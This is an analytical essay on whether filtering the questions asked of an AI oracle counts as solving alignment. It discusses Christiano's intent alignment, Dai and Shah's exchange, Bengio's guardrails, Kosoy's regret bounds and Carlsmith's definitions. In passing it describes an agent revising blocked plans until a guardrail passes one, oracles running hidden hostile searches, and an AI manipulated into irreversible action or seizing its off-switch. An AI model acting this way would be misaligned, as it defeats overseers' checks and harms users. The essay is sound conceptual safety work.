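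This helps when the oracle is honest and knows about a danger that the asker has missed. The check also reveals very little, since a person who reads only "withheld" does not see the design that would let them build the generator.

The checker could also reject questions with very unlikely premises. If a premise has zero probability, the training objective doesn't constrain the answer, so a hidden goal could determine it. A cut-off of 1 in 100 would also block the request for a full solution to alignment published within a year, if the chance of any such text appearing is about 1 in 900, as in the earlier figures. But it would block many harmless questions too, because almost any detailed scenario is unlikely.

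Limiting the risk from each answer does not limit the total risk. If the chance of *H* starts at one in a million and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The chance of *H* is then about 2 percent, although each answer looked almost harmless. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a fixed risk budget for a whole period of use. They also assume that not answering is the safe choice, which it may not be when a doctor asks about a dying patient.

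If the asker doubts the oracle's honesty, asking it whether a question is safe is circular. An oracle that works against its user can approve a question whose answer would help it do harm, so its verdict deserves no more trust than its other answers. Asking a second copy adds little protection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires the checker to be at least as capable as the system it checks, which rules out a weaker machine that people understand better. Even honest copies can share a blind spot. If a check misses one unsafe question in 100, two independent checks both miss one in 10,000, but two checks that miss the same questions still miss one in 100.

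A system might also fail to report something it has in some sense worked out. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to state what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem by making the predictor give its reasons in ordinary sentences and training it to assign consistent probabilities to those sentences. They accept that some internal beliefs may be impossible to put into words, and so may never appear in an explanation.

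In Dai's story the harm begins while the oracle is looking for an answer. To find out whether a question is dangerous, the oracle may have to work through much of it, which could start the same search. People could limit the oracle to a moment's thought, but it would then be likely to miss dangers that are hard to see.

Somebody also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say that *H* can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not what the predictor learns to pursue. The predictor therefore doesn't learn to look for gaps in the definition. But LawZero's first planned use is to screen the actions of other companies' AI systems, which do pursue goals. An agent that revises a blocked plan until the guardrail accepts it is in effect searching for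 gaps. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 500, and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has about an 86 percent chance of getting at least one through.

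## Would screening the questions count as solving alignment?

Suppose researchers have identified every question that would lead to catastrophe if put to Dai's oracle, and a filter blocks them all. The catastrophe never happens, although the asker is as careless as before and the oracle has not changed. Dai, Shah and Christiano argued in the comments on Christiano's post about whether this would be progress on intent alignment. They disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind.

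### How the exchange went

Shah first answered that Dai's story clearly showed a failure of competence. The human imitation would presumably say that it did not want the world to end, and it had not foreseen what its question would do. On this view the mistake is like buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, only far bigger. Shah conceded that motivation and competence do not separate perfectly. Nobody has a formal definition of motivation, so people working on competence would need to know in detail how others had solved motivation. He still hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later.

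Dai replied that, for the imitation and the oracle together, it also looked like a failure of motivation. Shah could have avoided this conclusion by considering only the aims of the part that starts the process. But Dai pointed out that this would also exclude inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers intended rather than one that training happened to produce. Dai then turned to screening, and found it "really counterintuitive" to say that working out beforehand which questions are safe was not part of aligning the pair.

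Shah now saw that Dai meant the whole system, while Shah had been thinking only of the imitation. He said the imitation was aligned all along, and knowing the safe questions made it more competent. He did not want to apply the distinction to the pair, because it was a group of agents. If pressed, he would say the pair fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single motivation. He didn't think the older definition-optimization decomposition handled the case any better.

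This surprised Dai, because HCH is also a group of agents and iterated amplification is meant to approximate it. If Christiano's idea did not apply to groups, it would not apply to his own design. Dai was fairly sure that Christiano would disagree with Shah, and Christiano did. He wrote that, to the extent that "trying to do X" is a useful concept, it applies just as well to a system of many agents as to a single agent.

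Dai asked whether the imitation and the oracle together were trying to do what H wants and also something else, or were aligned at some times and not at others. Christiano answered that the oracle is not aligned when someone asks it a question that causes malign optimization, and that the human and oracle together are not aligned "in situations where the human would pose such questions".

Shah roughly agreed. He withdrew his general claim about groups and said only that this pair had no single thing it was trying to do. Someone can therefore call the pair unaligned without being able to say what it is trying to do.

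Christiano never said outright whether screening would count as solving alignment. His second answer implies that it would, at least for the human and oracle as a pair. If the pair is unaligned only in situations where the human would ask the oracle a dangerous question, then a filter that removes all those situations leaves the pair aligned in the rest. His first answer implies that screening makes the oracle itself no more aligned, because it would still turn against anyone who got a bad question past the filter.

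### Dai's unanswered question

Dai noticed that Christiano's answer makes alignment a property of a system in a situation, so it's unclear what it means to say that an AI is aligned or that alignment is solved. Dai suggested that people might call an AI aligned if they had good grounds to think that, for a reasonable time, they could prevent it from meeting any situation in which it would stop being aligned. Dai's other suggestion was that anyone who uses the term may always need to have particular situations in mind.

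Christiano did not reply to this in the thread. Shah's comment came next, and it dealt with whether groups can have a single motivation.

Under Dai's first suggestion, whether an oracle counts as aligned can depend on how long a "reasonable time" is. Suppose that one question in ten million triggers dangerous behavior, and that people ask the oracle 10,000 questions a day. The chance that someone asks such a question is about 3 percent in a one-month trial and about 97 percent over ten years, so the same oracle with the same users might count as aligned for the trial but not for the decade.

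One could instead require good behaviour in every possible situation. In a later discussion of terminology, one proposal was to call an agent aligned if an arbitrarily powerful and competent agent could pursue the same objective to extremes without doing anything people would judge bad. Under this definition, nobody can become aligned by avoiding hard cases, but few people would meet it. A kind and sensible person might do terrible things after a week without sleep or after hearing a sufficiently clever argument, and most of us would still say that this person is trying to help.

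Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes a position closer to Dai's first suggestion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. He was responding to a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His standard is more realistic, but an AI can meet it trivially. An oracle that receives no questions has never behaved badly on any input, so it passes. A murderous oracle that may only be asked what 2 + 2 is also passes. A claim that an AI meets this standard is therefore only meaningful if it describes the inputs.

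### Where the system ends

According to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, anyone who talks about alignment has to say what must be aligned and with what. Researchers often disagree about what must be aligned without noticing. Shah and Dai, for example, agreed that H was the person whose wishes counted but didn't notice that they disagreed about what had to be aligned with those wishes.

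Both ways of drawing the boundary cause problems. If only the asker counts, a company could put a small, friendly model in front of a dangerous one, have the friendly model pass on every question, and call the product aligned. That seems clearly wrong, which is a good reason to side with Dai and judge the two models together.

But counting everything the asker sets in motion as part of the system changes Christiano's definition. In his post, an assistant can build an unaligned AI by mistake and still be aligned. Suppose developers connect a well-meaning imitation to an oracle, and the imitation's question starts a hostile search. On Christiano's later answer, the pair is unaligned. If the imitation had instead built the oracle itself and asked the same question, then by the post's rule it would be aligned but would have made a terrible mistake. The question and outcome are the same in both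 cases, which differ only in who installed the oracle.

One could reply that once the imitation finishes building the oracle, the two form a new, unaligned pair. This reply is consistent, but it gives the question "is this AI aligned?" two correct answers, and a person who hears only one may draw the wrong conclusion.

Whether screening can make the system aligned depends on whether the filter is part of the system. If it isn't, screening only changes which questions the system receives. A filter built into the oracle's software seems to be part of the system, and a rule that a supervisor enforces by reading each question seems not to be, though both may block exactly the same questions.

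In later discussions on LessWrong, one participant proposed that alignment is whatever makes turning on an AI a good idea. Another objected that this does not describe a real property of an agent. The same objection would apply to counting screening as alignment, since a filter can make it a good idea to use an oracle without improving the oracle itself.

### Whether a group can try to do one thing

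Christiano answers Shah's worry about groups by distinguishing coherent systems from incoherent ones. He calls a system coherent if, for example, its members have reached a Pareto efficient compromise, meaning that no change would make one member better off without making another worse off. It then makes sense to talk about a single thing the system is trying to do.

Suppose two gardeners share a plot. One wants roses and the other wants vegetables, and they agree to give half the ground to each. Under fairly general conditions, a group like this behaves as though it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' goals,

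*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well the plot suits each gardener and the weights reflect the bargain. An outsider could sensibly say what this garden is for. If the gardeners instead dig up each other's plants every night, both end up with bare earth, and nobody could say what the pair is trying to grow.

In Dai's pair, the imitation is trying to help H, but the oracle's search is aimed at something else, and the two have not agreed on a compromise. Christiano prefers to describe such systems as benign or not, instead of asking what they are trying to do. He also offered a more careful definition, though he did not think it was great: an AI is aligned with H if everything it is trying to do is "what H wants". Dai's pair is clearly unaligned under this definition, because one hostile search is enough to make it so, whatever else the pair is doing.

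The word "everything" makes the definition hard for large systems to meet, including Christiano's own HCH. Read literally, it would make a whole HCH tree unaligned as soon as one careless copy set others to work on something the user would hate. Shah thought HCH was plausibly one of the few coherent groups, though he wasn't sure. Dai disputed this in his last comment in the exchange, using the example of the copy that maximizes an approximation of the user's utility function.

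A single agent can have the same problem. Christiano mentioned AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. He thought even AIXI could put considerable effort into things other than reward when it seems to "know" that its actions won't bring any reward. Shah originally set the pair aside because it has no single motivation, and that reason could therefore apply to many systems that look like one agent.

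### Whether screening is a kind of boxing

Christiano's post excludes boxing from alignment because a box does not stop the AI's preferences from differing from its operator's. If filtering questions is a kind of boxing, then screening is not alignment work by his definition, even if his later comment implies otherwise.

Screening the questions an AI is asked differs from putting the AI in a box. Imagine a man who gambles away his savings whenever he enters a casino. If his family locked his bank account, he would still go to the casino and try to gamble, but he would fail. If they kept him out of casinos, he would never try. A box is like the locked account, because the AI still pursues the wrong thing and the box limits the damage. Filtering out dangerous questions is like keeping the man out of casinos. If alignment is about what a system is trying to do, the filter changes that and the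 box does not.

The weakness of this reply is that the man's inclination is the same in both cases. Christiano spoke of avoiding a difference in preferences, and people have preferences even when they are not acting on them. It is less clear whether an oracle does. It might have a lasting hostile goal and be waiting for an opening, in which case screening only denies it opportunities, much as a box would. Or the question itself might create the goal, as when someone asks for text that a hostile AI would have written, in which case screening does prevent the difference from arising. It would be hard to tell from the oracle's answers alone which of these is true.

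Christiano also reported in the thread that other people had wanted a wider definition. In 2017 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, had objected to Christiano's term "AI control" and suggested "AI alignment" instead. That discussion led to a compromise that defined the problem as coping with the fact that an AI is not trying to do what people want, "either by aligning incentives or by mitigating the effects of misalignment". Christiano said that this includes boxing. A filter also fits this definition, whether or not it counts as a box, because it is a way of coping with the problem.

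### Three remedies under four definitions

Builders could prevent Dai's catastrophe in at least three ways. They could build an oracle that would not harm its user, whatever the question. They could train the user to recognize and avoid dangerous questions. Or they could leave both unchanged and screen the questions.

All three act on the same sum. Let *n*(*x*) be the number of times question *x* reaches the oracle and *m*(*x*) the chance that the oracle works against the asker when it does. The expected number of hostile searches is

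Σ *n*(*x*) · *m*(*x*),

with the sum running over all questions. A better oracle lowers *m*. A better asker and a filter both lower *n*.

Suppose a careless asker sends 1,000 questions, ten of them unsafe, and the oracle turns hostile on all ten. The expected number of hostile responses falls from 10 to 0.1 if the oracle turns hostile on only one unsafe question in 100, if the asker sends only one unsafe question in 10,000, or if a filter stops 99 of every 100 unsafe questions. If somebody then copies the oracle and lets another careless person use it without the filter, the expected number stays at 0.1 with the better oracle but returns to 10 with the other two remedies.

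The better asker and the filter both keep dangerous questions away from the oracle without making the oracle itself less dangerous, so it is hard to defend counting the asker but not the filter as a contribution to the pair's alignment.

The Arbital wiki page *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the broadest definition in common use. It defines alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The table compares this definition with Christiano's, the compromise, and alignment on the inputs a system will receive.

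| Definition of alignment | Better oracle | Better asker | Screened questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's: the system is trying to do what H wants | Counts for the oracle and the pair | Counts for the pair; for the asker it is only competence | Counts for the pair if the filter is part of it; not for the oracle |
| Yudkowsky's: running the AI produces good outcomes | Counts | Counts if the asker is an AI; arguable if the asker is a person | Counts |
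| The compromise: make the AI try to do the right thing, or cope if it does not | Counts | Counts as coping | Counts as coping |
| Aligned on the inputs it will meet | Counts | Counts while the same asker uses the oracle | Counts while the filter is in place |

A better asker produces an odd result in the first row. Christiano counts an assistant's knowledge as competence, but if the asker learns which questions are dangerous, the pair is aligned in more situations. The same knowledge therefore counts as competence in the asker and as good motivation in the pair. In a sense, Shah was right about screening when it is judged by the asker alone, and Dai was right when it is judged by the pair.

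*AI alignment* also gives a reason for making the definition so broad. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because making a bridge that stays up is part of building bridges. A weight limit, perhaps the closest thing a bridge has to a list of permitted questions, does not make the bridge stronger, but a competent engineer would work it out along with everything else. The page's design principles include "whitelisting", which generally means allowing only what people have approved, though it doesn't mention questions there.

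Christiano objected that such a broad definition includes nearly everything. It would cover physics research if the results kept an AI from accidentally causing an exotic physical catastrophe. Dai was willing to exclude problems that AI does not make worse and that AI design is unlikely to solve. Screening questions would still count as part of alignment, because nobody would need to do it without an oracle.

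The first row of the table holds only if a question is unsafe because the oracle would work against the asker. The oracle that designs Wentworth's fusion generator does what its user asked, so it may already be aligned on Christiano's definition, and a filter that blocks the question makes up for the user's ignorance. Screening one list of forbidden questions could therefore be partly alignment work and partly not, depending on why each question is on the list.

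Even that depends on what "wants" means. Christiano told Dai he meant an idealized sense, close to what people would want if they understood the situation. The fusion user would surely want to hear about the bomb, and an oracle that knew this and said nothing would not be trying very hard to help. Others separate the two senses, calling an AI intent-aligned if it does what people mean now and value-aligned if it does what they would want after long reflection. On the narrower reading, an oracle that answers a foolish question exactly as its user intended still counts as aligned.

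### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, thought that arguments like these showed a defect in the concept of intent alignment. She called it too ill-defined to build on and, where it is well defined, too weak to deal with the urgent part of the problem.

Kosoy's simplest example was an AI that watches people to infer what they want, but makes mistaken assumptions about how people behave, so it arrives at a completely wrong goal and pursues it. Is the AI trying to do what its user wants but wrong about what that is, or is it trying to do something else? Shah said that the AI as she described it was not aligned, though he could see that the case was fuzzy. Kosoy concluded that the answer depends on how people interpret an algorithm, not only on the algorithm. Shah agreed, except that he didn't think the interpreter had to be human, and he thought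 an interpretation could still be good evidence of whether a system was safe.

If motives depend on interpretation, Shah's "incompetent asker" and Dai's "unaligned pair" can both be fair descriptions of the same events, and no experiment on the system will show that either is wrong.

To show that good intentions are not enough, Kosoy described an AI called Alpha that sincerely wants to help. A hostile superintelligence, Beta, persuades Alpha that it may be living in a simulation that Beta runs. In the simulated world, the user would approve some irreversible action, so Alpha takes it, and the real user suffers the consequences. Shah accepted that this was possible but saw no argument that it was likely. He was more worried about AIs with the wrong goals.

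Kosoy would replace the question about motives with a proof about results. Researchers would design a way for the AI to learn, state their assumptions about the world precisely, and then prove a "regret bound". Regret is the amount by which a system falls short of what it could have achieved if it had known the relevant facts from the start. If *V*\*(*e*) is the best achievable result in a possible world *e*, and *V*(*e*) is the result the system actually gets, a bound guarantees that

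Σ P(*e*) · (*V*\*(*e*) − *V*(*e*)) ≤ *b*

for some small *b*, where P(*e*) is the weight given to each world beforehand. If the pair of asker and oracle destroys the world, the shortfall is enormous, and it makes no difference whether the cause was a careless asker or a hostile search.

Kosoy's own proposal already includes screening questions, although in it the AI asks and the human answers. The AI must begin with actions that are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing or asking its user a question. But a question can manipulate the person who answers it, so the AI may ask only "quantilized" questions, which roughly means that it picks at random among many reasonably good questions instead of choosing the best one. If one manipulative question scores highest among 1,000, an AI that always picks the top question will ask it every time, while an AI that picks at random from the best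 100 will ask it 1% of the time.

Kosoy listed limiting the questions among 14 features of a scheme meant to solve alignment in a strong sense, and said she could not tell which were necessary for intent alignment. Shah answered that limiting the questions was a method for achieving a feature, something like not manipulating the user, which he would expect an intent-aligned AI to have. By the same reasoning, screening the questions people ask an oracle is one way to achieve part of alignment, and building an oracle that needed no screening would be another.

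Shah defended working with a vague idea by imagining someone who has to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin gave more heads than tails. The person can build one of two machines to report the tosses. One is easy to build but misreports each toss 1 percent of the time. The other is perfect, but there is only an even chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine leads to the right answer about 97 percent of the time. Trying to build the perfect one succeeds about 75 percent of the time, if the person guesses when it isn't ready. The comparison is persuasive as long as errors are small and independent, but a mistaken idea of what the system is could produce the same error on every toss.

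Kosoy hopes her alternative will rule out dangers indirectly. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on its objective, so a proof that the AI scores well would also prove that it does not seize the switch. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* is sceptical of this kind of argument and holds that researchers need to tackle such dangers directly. Any proof also depends on its assumptions, so a theorem about an oracle that receives only listed questions would no longer apply once somebody switched off the filter.

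### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith avoids the question of motives in a different way. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), starts with two aims. People want the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and they want to avoid "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against the wishes of their users and designers end up running the planet. He then distinguishes three ways of succeeding at the second aim:

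- People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents.
- They *handle* it if they build such agents without losing control, but cannot safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities.
- They *solve* it if they can do that as well, and get the main benefits.

His example of handling the problem is an agent that people can use safely only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematical research. An oracle that is safe only for a list of approved questions fits this description well. If the oracle is a superintelligent agent, screening its questions handles the alignment problem without solving it.

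Whether screening would count depends on which questions are approved. If they were enough to get most of the oracle's potential benefits for people, that would seem to count as a solution under Carlsmith's definition, even if the oracle would still turn hostile when asked other questions. He deliberately leaves open what part the AI's motivations play. He cares most about safe help with the arrival of advanced AI, which includes designing safer successors, improving cooperation between governments and making wise decisions about hard ethical questions. A list of formal theorems would provide little of that help.

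An oracle that is safe for every question might not count as a solution either. LawZero's Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, and Carlsmith mentions non-agentic AIs as one way to get AI's benefits without building the dangerous kind. If Scientist AI worked as planned, it would *avoid* the problem rather than solve it. Carlsmith does not use "avoid" as a criticism, since he counts getting the benefits without losing control as a victory on any of the three routes.

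Carlsmith's definition also gives a rough answer to Dai's question to Christiano. Under this definition, the problem is solved when somebody has safe access to the main benefits, even if they lose control of a later system. The solution does not have to work for the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, stay competitive with reckless rivals, or keep people safe forever, or even for the next few decades. Carlsmith grants that it sounds strange to say that someone solved a problem and then failed at it, but he accepts this because people in that position would have superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

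This means that screening could count as a success even if it worked only temporarily. A screening list that worked for one oracle for a year would count, if that year's answers were valuable enough. That is a sensible goal for a research group, but most people who hear that someone has solved alignment would probably expect more.

Carlsmith's narrow definition of loss of control also excludes some disasters. If the fusion design spreads and people build bombs with it, no AI has seized power, so the disaster is outside the problem he describes. Flattery that slowly changes someone's values may be outside it too, unless it amounts to manipulation in pursuit of power. He expects borderline cases of manipulation to be less serious than flagrant ones, but admits that some might matter a great deal.

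A LessWrong commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* was very uncertain about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, and did not want humanity to "bet the universe on any particular metaethical theory". This worry applies to every definition of solving alignment that mentions what people want. If there are moral truths that people can get wrong, an oracle could give its users exactly what they want, even after reflection, and still help bring about a bad future. No list of questions would prevent that unless its writers happened to have the right theory.

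### Who does the work

How a problem is labeled influences who works on it. In Shah's scheme, motivation is the urgent half and competence can largely wait. If screening counts as competence, it can be left for later or to the people who train operators, but if it is part of aligning the human and the oracle as a pair, the researchers who build the oracle have to do it before anybody uses the system.

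Dai objected mainly to using the distinction to move some urgent problems out of "AI alignment", which seemed to imply that they mattered less. These problems included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano accepted part of the criticism. He said it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and he should not have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He still wanted separate names so that people could work on the problems separately and compare their importance. He has put mistakes of competence under "AI safety", and screening could also go there without being treated as optional.

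Some of the disagreement is about facts and would remain even if everyone agreed on what "alignment" meant. Jha and colleagues make this point about the wider field, arguing that hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it unlikely. Similarly, Shah could leave competence for later because he expected well-meaning AIs to make mostly small mistakes. If careless questions to a powerful oracle often led to disaster, screening them would be urgent whether or not it counted as part of alignment.

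The choice of whether to call screening "alignment" can still do harm if researchers divide their work by that label. Jha and colleagues point to evidence that people who work on preventing AI takeover and people who work on AI's social effects mostly cite others in their own group. They recommend that conferences give the different kinds of alignment work separate tracks and reviewers. Screening would not fit neatly into one track, since it involves the oracle's aims, its users' habits and the effects of its answers on everyone else. A separate track would give work on screening qualified reviewers, but it could also make that work easier for the oracle's builders to ignore.

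### What a developer may claim

A developer who has thoroughly tested a filter might want to announce that its oracle is aligned. That claim is defensible under three of the four definitions in the table. But a customer who took "aligned" in Christiano's sense, as a description of the oracle itself, would believe the oracle is trying to help no matter what they ask. They might then see no harm in removing the filter to use more of the oracle's abilities.

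Dai feared a similar confusion among researchers. If someone writes that they are cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work, a reader who remembers that he works on alignment might look up MIRI's broader use of the word and conclude that the writer thinks the whole problem of getting good outcomes from AI is fairly easy. Christiano agreed to be more careful and said he usually describes his aim as building an AI that is at least trying to help people get what they want.

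Jha and colleagues ask researchers to name what they are aligning and the standard they are aligning it with. The developer of a screened oracle would also have to state which questions get through, who asks them, how long the tests ran and what the oracle does when the filter fails. "This oracle, with this filter, showed no hostile behaviour on 100,000 questions from our own staff" is a less exciting claim than "our oracle is aligned", but a buyer could see that it doesn't cover other groups of users.

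The same vagueness affects regulation. The EU's AI Act refers to AI's "alignment with human intent" and calls for evaluations with suitable technical tools, but Jha and colleagues point out that its auditing provisions do not separate different meanings of alignment. An auditor who follows Christiano's definition would have to look for hostile aims in the oracle itself, with the filter off, while one who follows the compromise could test the oracle and filter together and pass a product that the first would fail.

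Neither audit can replace the other, because testing with the filter in place shows what customers will probably experience, while testing without it shows how much depends on the filter. That dependence matters if a thief copies the oracle or an engineer disables the filter by mistake. Testing without the filter is also more dangerous, because the auditor has to ask the oracle the forbidden questions.
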